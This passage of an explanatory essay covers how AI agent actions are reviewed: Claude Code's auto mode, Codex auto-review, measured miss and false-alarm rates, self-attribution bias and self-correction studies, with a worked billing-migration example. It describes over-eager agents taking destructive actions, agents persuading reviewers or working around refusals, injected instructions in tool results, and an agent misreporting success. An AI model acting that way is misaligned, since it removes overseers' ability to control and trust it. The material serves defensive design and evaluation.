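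Looser matching raised the success rate to 97.7% but put 2.3% of edits in the wrong place without warning. That share rose to 39% when one edit changed two separate passages. A stricter version accepted an approximate match only if it was close and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only about half of the single edits to changed files.

These checks only test whether an action can run as written, so they could still allow a valid command that destroys the invoices table. The study's test errors were also artificial. All 42 commands that Althoubi tried from a Claude model were valid, so the study doesn't show how many real mistakes the program would catch.

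A program can also enforce rules about an action's effects. Dhuri's filter did this, and the billing agent's filter refuses any migration without a recent backup. But a program can't easily decide whether "clean up old branches" covers the branches on a shared server. A model is used because that decision requires interpreting the request.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, which suggests that many click without reading. In auto mode, a separate model decides instead. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that interactive terminal sessions have started in this mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

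The harness allows read-only tools, actions covered by the user's narrow rules, and edits to project files, which version control can reverse, without review. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewing model. It also suspends broad rules such as "allow any Python command", since they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The model reviews each action in two stages. It first answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it judges the same material again, reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs on only a few.

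The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. In tests on over-eager actions, adding both back made the reviewer worse. Leaving out the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

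This design makes some honest mistakes hard to spot. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent got the ID from a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing facts. The reviewer now gets the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether the destination is public before code leaves the machine.

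### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more heavily on a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The agent works without review inside those limits. When it asks to go beyond them, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish.

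| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Any action that the fixed rules don't settle | A request to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What follows a refusal | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route | The same, with an instruction not to reach the same outcome by a workaround |
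| When repeated refusals stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Including tool results gives the Codex reviewer more information when the agent has misjudged its target, but it also exposes the reviewer to whatever those results contain. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer can also run its own read-only checks but rarely does.

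A user can overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. If a review times out, the harness tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

The reviewer's workload depends on which actions the builder allows without review. OpenAI advises widening the sandbox to cover routine work, or adding narrow rules such as permission to run one test command, before configuring the reviewer to approve many harmless requests. Internally, OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with fixed lists of websites that Codex may or may not contact, and with rules that allow commands that inspect a system without changing it.

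### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies have published error rates for their own products. All the figures in this table are self-reported, with the most recent test first.

| Reviewer and test | Sample | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (August 2026) | 1,053 | 11% | |
| Auto-review, synthetic over-eager actions (April 2026) | not given | 9.7% | |
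| Auto-review, requests that users had approved (April 2026) | not given | | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, real over-eager actions (earlier post) | 52 | 17% | |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks (earlier post) | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode, employees' ordinary tool calls (earlier post) | 10,000 | | 0.4% |

The test in the first row also measured how well people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Still, the result suggests that a person who has to approve every action is an unreliable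 final safeguard.

The 17% miss rate is more relevant to the billing agent because it comes from real over-eager actions. It represents about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history.

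The second stage of review accounts for part of this rate. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the over-eager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the over-eager actions through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include a migration of every customer's invoices.

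*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside measurement of five permission systems. It uses 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes simulated banking and office work, and tests whether each system allows calls that the tasks don't need. For example, when the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200, setting it to 0.01 and checking the account balance are both unnecessary calls. The main score is the share of unnecessary calls that a system allows, weighted from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

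Auto mode scored 0.30, against 0.08 to 0.13 for the other four systems. Allowing every tool that a task needs, with any arguments, scored 0.36. However, auto mode refused at most 8 of the 316 calls that the tasks were entitled to make, and switching it on reduced the share of completed tasks only from 92.4% to 89.0%. Its designers wanted to block dangerous actions rather than every unnecessary one, so this score is a stricter test than the one they set themselves. But Progent scored 0.10 and completed as many tasks as an agent with no permission system, so a reviewer doesn't have to be permissive to preserve completion. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on identical input, 4% to 5% of auto mode's verdicts changed.

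### The acting model as its own reviewer

A builder can ask the agent itself, rather than a separate reviewer, whether the action it has just proposed is safe. This takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of self-check works as well as a fresh review. Models judged the same action both when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work and when a user presented it in a new conversation.

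The model's ratings of code patches separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly in a new conversation (AUROC 0.99). AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model had written the patch in the previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose most for bad patches. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when judging it as its own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had taken the action itself.

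The bias seems to come from where the action appears in the conversation. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch barely changed its rating, and letting it reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the bias. The remedy is to copy the action and the relevant history into a new conversation, where even the same model can judge the action. The tasks were short and simple, so we don't know how large the effect is in a long session. There is also little reason to expect an AUROC of 0.99 elsewhere, since the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on harder software tasks could barely tell good patches from bad.

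A different model isn't necessarily a better auditor. In one of Wang's experiments, where the auditor's verdicts were binding, agents achieved the unwanted goal in 4.5% of runs when each model audited its own plans and in 10.3% when models from different companies audited each other. All the failures in the cross-company runs came from one pairing, in which Claude Opus 4.7 audited GPT-5.5.

### Eight correct blocks among fifty-eight

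As in code review, most of the actions an evaluator blocks can be harmless when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the evaluator catches 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then block 8 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
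| Allowed | 2 | about 9,940 | about 9,942 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

About 14% of blocks are correct (8 of about 58). Catching all ten harmful actions would raise that share only to about 17% (10 of 60), while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 44% (8 of 18).

How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after an action is blocked. If the agent usually finds another route, 50 false alarms lead to 50 retries. If each one interrupts a person, that person learns that about six in seven warnings are false and may start approving the actions without checking them.

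Letting harmless actions run without review also helps. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused 7, and the agent then found a safer route in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. If the evaluator in the example judged only 720 actions, including all ten harmful ones, it would raise about 4 false alarms, and 8 of its 12 blocks would be correct. This works only if the harmful actions reach the reviewer, because any that the agent can carry out inside the sandbox will run without review.

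By the same arithmetic, Althoubi's command checker would be much less precise for an agent that rarely issues invalid commands. In the benchmark, 97.5% of the commands it rejected were invalid, but so were four fifths of all the commands. If only 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, the full version would reject about 96 invalid commands and 990 valid ones out of 10,000. That is a strong reason to let the options check warn but not block.

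### Harm spread over several steps

Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose the billing agent finds that the server lacks the disk space to rewrite the invoices table. It deletes an old backup to make room, then runs the migration. An evaluator that judges each command alone could approve both, because freeing disk space is routine and the engineer may have approved the migration. But the backup was the only one, so a faulty migration could not be undone.

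A reviewer that can see earlier actions has a better chance of catching harm spread across several steps. In auto mode, the reviewing model treats joined shell commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to judge what the script does. Edits inside the project skip review, so the reviewer first checks a harmful script when the agent proposes to run it.

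Delegation can also hide a series of steps, because a helper agent receives its instructions as if a user had written them, and everything it does may then look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task when the main agent delegates it, and check the helper's full list of actions when the work comes back. The first check can block the delegation, but the second only attaches a warning to the results, since the helper has already acted.

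A permission system can also tighten its rules as the task proceeds. Progent rewrites its policy after each tool result, for example to restrict a tool to the account the agent has just looked up. When Sharma and colleagues froze the policy at the start of each task, Progent's score for unnecessary calls rose from 0.10 to 0.16. But rewriting the policy also meant that Progent sometimes allowed a legitimate call at one point in a task and refused it at another.

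For the billing agent, the backup rule solves the first problem if the program checks for a usable backup at the moment of the migration, regardless of what the agent did earlier. Other harms add up over many actions that are each allowed. If the agent may issue refunds of up to $100 without approval, a program that checks each refund separately would allow 200 refunds of $90, a total of $18,000. A program that keeps a running total could stop the agent at $1,000 and ask a person.

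## Testing whether an evaluator's judgment can be trusted

Whether an agent does better work with an evaluator depends on the evaluator's two error rates, how often the agent's work was right to begin with, and what the agent does after a rejection. If a critic wrongly rejects the billing agent's migration script, the rejection does no harm when the agent resubmits the same script, but it leads to damaged invoices when the agent introduces a fault while trying to repair the script.

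### When review followed by revision helps

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its answers right. A critic reviews every answer, and the agent revises the ones that the critic flags. Four more numbers determine the outcome:

- *a*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right answers that the critic flags.
- *b*, the breakage rate, is the chance that revising a right answer makes it wrong.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags (one minus the miss rate).
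- *r*, the repair rate, is the chance that revising a flagged wrong answer makes it right.

The system loses an answer when the critic flags a right one and the revision breaks it, which happens in a share *pab* of all cases. It gains one when the critic flags a wrong answer and the revision repairs it, in a share (1 − *p*)*dr*. Therefore:

new accuracy = *p* − *pab* + (1 − *p*)*dr*

The table shows one critic, with *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, applied to two agents that each answer 1,000 questions.

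| | Agent that is right 80% of the time | Agent that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at first | 800 | 950 |
| Right answers flagged, then broken | 80, then 24 | 95, then 28.5 |
| Wrong answers flagged, then repaired | 100, then 40 | 25, then 10 |
| Right answers afterwards | 816 | 931.5 |

The critic raises the weaker agent's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.816 but lowers the stronger agent's from 0.95 to 0.9315. Gains and losses balance when the initial accuracy *p* equals *dr* / (*dr* + *ab*), which for this critic is 0.2 / 0.23, or about 87%. Running tests before accepting a revision might cut *b* from 0.3 to 0.1, which would raise the balance point to about 95%.

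The formula in *The Intervention Paradox*, where *p* was the share of failures, used one number for successes ruined (here *ab*) and another for failures rescued (here *dr*). Splitting each number into two factors shows a builder what to fix, since a high *a* is a fault in the critic and a high *b* a fault in the revision.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many answers 29 open models broke and how many they repaired when they reviewed their own work without new information. BoolQ, one of the benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage.

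| Model and benchmark | Right at first | Right answers broken (*ab*) | Wrong answers repaired (*dr*) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

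The formula treats the four rates as fixed, but they may worsen as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reflection, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 20%. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting a problem up wrongly, and that rereading seldom exposes these.

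### The case against self-correction in 2023 and 2024

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can improve an answer by reviewing it without external feedback. Huang and colleagues, whose GPT-4 results on school mathematics appeared earlier, also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. After two rounds of review, every model was less accurate than before on every benchmark it was tested on. The largest drop was for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that benchmark often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems seems to push it towards one of them. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points after two rounds, or two or three answers out of 200.

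GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when an answer key was used to stop the loop at a correct answer. Guessing can explain nearly all of that gain. Each question has five options, so a model that has picked a wrong one and then tries two of the other four at random will find the right one half the time. This alone would raise accuracy to 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. One involved debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds, using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The other was in Self-Refine, which asked a model to write a text from 20 to 30 given words but made clear only in the feedback prompt that every word had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement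 in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, more than Self-Refine's revised drafts had, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues generalized this last point. A test of whether a model can correct itself should start from the best answer it can give, with a full prompt and any tool the reviewer will have. If only the reviewer may search the web, the test can show that the final answers are good, but not that reviewing beats searching at the start. By this standard, they found no study published up to May 2024 in which a prompted model reliably improved its own answers on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable external feedback, on some tasks where checking is unusually easy, and in models trained for it, often on more than 100,000 examples. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback, since models could usually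 fix an error once it was pointed out.

### How newer models change the picture

It is now too strong to say in general that models "cannot self-correct". In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark and did no net harm in the other 43. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. The study also tested five wordings of the review prompt on BoolQ with eleven models. Average accuracy fell with all five, least with a neutral request and more when the prompt urged the model to change its answer.

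Some of Zhang's largest gains probably come from weak first answers. Qwen2.5-7B solved 21.7% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, while a 7B model from the same family solved 88.7% of the sample in Mirzaei's experiment. Zhang scores an answer as wrong when the program can't extract it, and some runs limited responses to a very short length. A second pass may therefore have fixed the format or finished a calculation that the limit had cut off. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this kind of unfair starting point.

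*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that added correction methods brought only small gains to DeepSeek-V3, which it counts as a reasoning model. Its explanation is that models trained to reason already check their work while they produce the first answer. But such training doesn't guarantee that a model will notice an error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost meaningful accuracy, and on one mathematics benchmark two non-reasoning models recovered about as well as QwQ, a reasoning model.

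*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of reasoning models. The researchers gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and had GPT-4.1 grade each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. The models could revise their answers for up to five turns. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3%, DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points, and the commercial reasoning models' changes ranged from −0.8 to +2.6 points. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from about 19% to 98.4%.

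The feedback in the guided condition resembles an answer key because it lists the items that the grader checks. The results are therefore little guide to performance in deployment, but they separate finding errors (*d*) from repairing them (*r*). These models could repair almost anything once they knew what was missing, so their weakness was finding it. Repair is harder in tool use. In *CCTU* (2026), which tests tool calls under complex constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors after detailed feedback, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%. A reasoning mode helped some models and hurt others, which sometimes became more committed to a wrong approach.

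*FIRE*, by Agarwal and Jain (2026) of the company Failproof AI, reports the most direct test for agents. An agent running on a mid-priced GPT-5.6 model attempted 14 command-line tasks twice under each of five conditions. It succeeded in 11 of 28 attempts with no intervention, 11 with a general instruction to verify the result, and 12 with an instruction to reconsider the solution. It succeeded in 17 with targeted instructions, which the researchers had written from earlier failures and which appeared only when the agent reached a risky state. With 28 attempts per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the general prompts, but nothing suggests a large one.

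### Tasks where judging is easier than producing

Defenders of self-correction reply that a model may recognise a good answer even when it can't reliably produce one. This is plainly true of some problems. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the solver must set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula is true. Finding such a setting can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires substituting the values.

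In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second pass improves the answers of five models. On SAT, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, correcting about 74% of the wrong answers and changing none of the right ones to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Across the parts of BBEH, the average gain tended to be larger where two other models rated answers easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Tasks such as recommending a film, where there is little to check, showed almost no gain or a loss.

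These results support the claim that a second pass can find errors on checkable tasks. They don't show that reviewing is the best use of the extra calls, because Stav and colleagues compared it only with a single answer, not with generating several answers and keeping one that satisfied the formula.

Kamoi and colleagues give further examples of answers that are easier to check than to produce. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A reviewer can check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time. Many such checks don't need a model's judgment, since a few lines of code can evaluate a SAT formula or do the arithmetic for a Game of 24 answer. The billing agent can also have a program confirm that the invoices add up to the same total before and after the migration. A model is more useful for checks that require reading,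 such as whether any other code depends on negative totals.

### Shared errors and self-preference

A second check protects against only those faults that the first one misses and it catches. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of bad commands. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same commands, they still miss 20%, and the second check has added nothing but cost. For two checks with the same miss rate *m*, the general formula is:

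joint miss rate = *m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*)

Here *φ* is the correlation between the two checks' errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12%, three times the rate for independent errors. However, correlation lowers the false alarm rate if either check can block a command. Two checks that each reject 10% of good commands together reject 19% when their errors are independent and 10% when they are identical.

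Two calls to the same model can fail together because of shared error or self-preference. In a *shared error*, both calls lack the same knowledge or misread the task in the same way. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to judge its own work more favourably than identical work from elsewhere. The reviewer model described earlier showed self-preference when it was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch presented as its own work.

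*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured a related failure, in which models correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own reply. Tsui placed the error in one or the other, changed nothing else, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the success rate for errors in the model's reply to the rate for errors in the user's message. It averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning training. A model would have a blind spot of about that size if it recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message but only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed and didn't use it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary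 fine-tuning examples rarely show anyone correcting a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models constantly do.

Tsui had inserted those errors, and some were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3. When models' own uncorrected errors were moved into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They might have caught more if explicitly asked for a review. Even so, the results suggest that a new conversation removes self-preference but leaves most shared errors in place.

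Giving two checks different information does more to reduce shared errors than giving them different roles. If one check is a reviewer reading the billing migration and the other is a trial run on a copy of the database, they have little reason to miss the same faults. Using a model from another company may help, but that model may also have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data. The only way to know is to run both checks on the same faulty cases and count how many both miss. If each check misses 40 of 200 cases, both should miss about 8 if their errors are independent. If both miss 30, the joint miss rate is 15%, and the second check catches only a quarter of the cases the first missed.

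### How to test an evaluator

The following procedure measures every quantity in the accuracy formula:

1. Collect cases from the agent's real work, both right and wrong, and label each one. Keep the cases used to adjust the evaluator's prompt apart from those used to test it.
2. Run the evaluator exactly as it will run in deployment, and calculate its miss rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Let the agent revise every case that the evaluator flags. Count repaired and broken cases separately.
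4. Put the rates into the formula, and check the prediction against complete runs with and without the evaluator.
5. Give the agent without the evaluator the same budget to spend on retries, and compare the results.
6. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the kind of task changes.

The collection must include correct answers, because bad cases alone can't reveal false alarms. It must also be large enough to estimate the miss rate usefully. If an evaluator misses 10 of 50 bad cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If it misses none of 50, the rate could still be as high as about 6%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes around 300 bad cases without a miss. A builder may need that many when the evaluator checks a command that could corrupt every invoice.

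A system may keep an answer after review because of a software default rather than the reviewer's judgment. Zhang examined the records of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that accuracy was identical before and after review. The reviewer had explicitly told the system to keep 869 answers, and the system had kept another 432 by default. A builder who saw only the final accuracy could mistake that default for careful judgment, so a test should count missing or unreadable verdicts separately.

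Revision rates are also worth checking, because an agent that revises nearly everything isn't using the review to distinguish good work from bad. Stav and colleagues found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to reconsider its clues in the word game Codenames, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

To compare at equal compute, the builder should count tokens rather than calls, and choose among the retries by a vote or a test that the deployed agent could run. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a strict version of this comparison for a method that interrupts a reasoning model and redirects it. Each correction reuses the earlier reasoning, so the experimenters give the uncorrected model the larger token allowance. Extra computation therefore can't explain a gain from the corrections.

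Interrupting an agent may also help it, regardless of the message's content. Agarwal and Jain controlled for this with a sham that stopped the agent at the same moments as their targeted instructions but showed it a generic request to review its work. The agent succeeded in 10 of 28 attempts with the sham and 17 with the targeted instructions, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 46). Their main significance test fell just short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.061), so the result needs repeating. The same design can test whether the content of any critic's comments matters.

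If a system revises only some answers, its builder should compare it with revising none and revising all. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the selective system scored 86.0%, against 80.8% with no revision and 72.3% with every answer revised. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the selective system left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. These figures are exploratory because Zhang couldn't confirm that all the classifiers were tested only on new cases.

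A new model changes *p* and all four rates, so an old result can mislead in either direction. The same can happen with a new task. Zheng and colleagues trained a critic on GSM8K, where it raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 94.8% to 95.4% by discarding suspect solutions. On AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams, a critic trained on the same data slightly lowered the vote's accuracy, from 60.7% to 60.3%.

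### Where reliable labels come from

For Reflexion, the label records whether the attempt succeeded, and it should come from a check that the agent can't see or influence. Agarwal and Jain describe an agent that wrote a server, confirmed that it answered and stopped. The server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the benchmark's verifier found nothing running. An evaluator that read only the trajectory would probably have recorded a success. After the billing agent's attempt ends, a separate program should therefore run the nightly job on the test copy and compare every invoice with an independently calculated total. Labelling the lessons takes more work, because the builder has to retry the same failed task several times with the lesson and several times without it.

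In the accuracy formula, *b* then becomes the chance that a new attempt fails after the evaluator wrongly rejects a good one. That chance can be high on a difficult task because Reflexion starts over. Keeping the rejected result until the new one passes the same check limits the loss.

In a generator-critic arrangement, the labels apply to drafts. For code, they can come from hidden tests and bugs found later. For essays or reports, experts can write a checklist. Lee and colleagues first tested their checklist items on reference answers and dropped the 1.1% that a good answer failed. Six specialists with doctorates then examined 854 of the items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. Drafts labelled "right" need equally careful checking, because a draft may have no reported faults only because nobody has looked for them.

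Testers can get more labels with little effort by planting faults. For example, a tester can change 100.0 back to 100 in a sound migration script and know exactly what the fault is. However, Tsui's results show that models can treat planted and natural errors very differently, so a builder should report results for the two separately and rely mainly on the natural errors.

Testing runtime self-critique requires two labels for each proposed action, one for its effect and one for whether the user authorised it. To find the effect, the tester can restore a copy of the system, run the command there and compare the state before and after. Authorisation requires interpretation, so two people should judge it independently, using the user's request and the written policy. If they disagree, the policy may be unclear, and there is no settled answer to compare the evaluator's with.

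Production logs alone are misleading because they don't show what a blocked command would have done. The tester should replay a sample of blocked commands on the copy to find false alarms, and examine a sample of allowed commands to find misses. Harmful commands are so rare that a random sample may contain none, so the tester has to add known bad cases. If these resemble real ones, the measured miss and false-alarm rates still apply, but the builder has to recalculate the share of blocks that are correct using the real frequency of harmful commands.

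## Choosing and combining the three

A builder who has measured an evaluator's error rates still has to decide where in the agent to use it, which depends on the failure it should catch. Most agents can fail in several ways, and a single check rarely works for all of them.

### The decision in order

1. List the failures that matter. Describe each as an event that somebody could observe, such as "refunds disappear from the invoices table". An entry like "the agent makes a mistake" gives a check nothing to look for.
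2. For each failure, ask whether the company can undo it, whether the same kind of task will come up again, and when a reliable signal first exists.
3. Place the check at the moment of that signal. If the signal comes only after damage that nobody can undo, change the task by rehearsing the action on a copy, making a backup first or leaving the decision to a person.
4. Choose the evaluator. Use a program where code can settle the question and a model where the answer depends on reading. Give the model tools if the facts it needs are outside the text.
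5. Decide whether the verdict only advises or binds the harness.
6. Set a budget for attempts, revisions, critic calls and retries after a refusal, and decide what happens when each runs out.

Writing a lesson requires a model call, and the stored lesson takes up space in every later prompt. Storing it is worthwhile only if the agent will face the task again, even if that is just the next attempt.

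For the fifth step, let *D* be the damage from a harmful action, *C* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the action is harmful. Blocking is the better choice when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If restoring the invoices would take 40 hours and a false block wastes 10 minutes, the harness should block any migration with more than a 0.4% chance of doing damage. A threshold that low would stop nearly everything if it applied to every command, so a strict check should cover only a narrow set of commands. The calculation also depends on a trustworthy probability, and models greatly overestimated their own success in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues. For the few commands that matter most, requiring specific evidence is safer than asking a model for a probability.

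### The billing job

| Failure | Can the company undo it? | Will it recur? | First reliable signal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The migration damages live invoices | Only from a backup | With any migration | A rehearsal on a copy | Binding check on the command |
| The table lock stops payments | No | With any large table | A timed rehearsal | A condition in the same binding check |
| The patch mishandles refunds | Yes, until the job runs on live data | With any change to billing code | Tests and the refund code, once a draft exists | Critic with tests |
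| The job fails again on the test copy | Yes, by resetting the copy | On the next attempt | The end of the attempt | Stored lesson |

The agent makes all its attempts on the test copy and never holds the password for the live database. Once the agent has drafted the patch and the migration script, the harness runs the tests, and a critic reads the drafts, the test results and the rest of the repository. The harness rejects any patch that fails the tests. The critic's comments are advisory, because the agent can still correct the draft and a false alarm shouldn't force it to rewrite working code. Two rounds of criticism are enough to start with.

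If the job still fails on the test copy, the agent writes a lesson, the harness resets the copy, and the agent tries again, up to three times in all. The prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a study of memory for tool-using agents, asks for five fields in each lesson. For the missing cents, they might read:

- Title: Converting whole cents to dollars
- Guidance: Divide by 100.0 and compare the totals before and after, because PostgreSQL drops the remainder when it divides integers.
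- Evidence: On the test copy, an invoice for 1999 cents became $19.00.
- When it applies: Writing a migration that divides an integer column
- Confidence: High

The evidence field lets a later reader check the lesson, and the field for when the lesson applies keeps it out of unrelated tasks. The same prompt includes an instruction for the model not to claim that one episode proves a lesson will work in future.

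Once an attempt succeeds, the agent proposes running the migration on the live database. A program then checks that the script is byte-for-byte identical to the one that passed rehearsal, that the rehearsal left the invoice total unchanged and kept the table lock short enough, that a recent backup can be restored, and that the billing job isn't running. A reviewing model judges whether the engineer's request covers a change to the live database. Because the stakes are high, a person gives the final approval, with the rehearsal results on the same screen.

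### What the checks cost

Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success, independent of the others, and the agent stops when it succeeds or after three attempts. It makes a second attempt half the time and a third attempt a quarter of the time, so it averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 attempts per task and solves 87.5% of tasks.

It is optimistic to assume that attempts are independent. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half also has a 50% success rate on first attempts, but all its retries fail, so it averages two attempts per task and still solves only 50%. If the second attempt fails the same way as the first, it may be better to call a person than to run a third.

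Suppose an attempt contains 40 actions, five of them risky, and each check uses 2% as much compute as an unchecked attempt. Checking every action adds 80% to the compute for an attempt, while checking only the risky ones adds 10%. Over 1.75 attempts, checking every action brings the total to the compute of 3.15 unchecked attempts, compared with about 1.93 for checking only the risky ones.

The 2% figure is plausible for a check by a model that reviews the agent's work. With 40 actions, each action is 2.5% of an attempt, so the check is equivalent to 0.8 of an action. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how many tokens several kinds of feedback use for agents that write code to operate simulated apps. A reflection by the agent's own model used 0.30 times as many tokens as an ordinary step with one model and 0.48 times as many with another. A critic that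 inspected the state of the apps used 0.84 and 2.28 times as many. At 2.28, checking every action would add 228% to the tokens used in an attempt. A fixed program uses almost no compute, so it can check every action.

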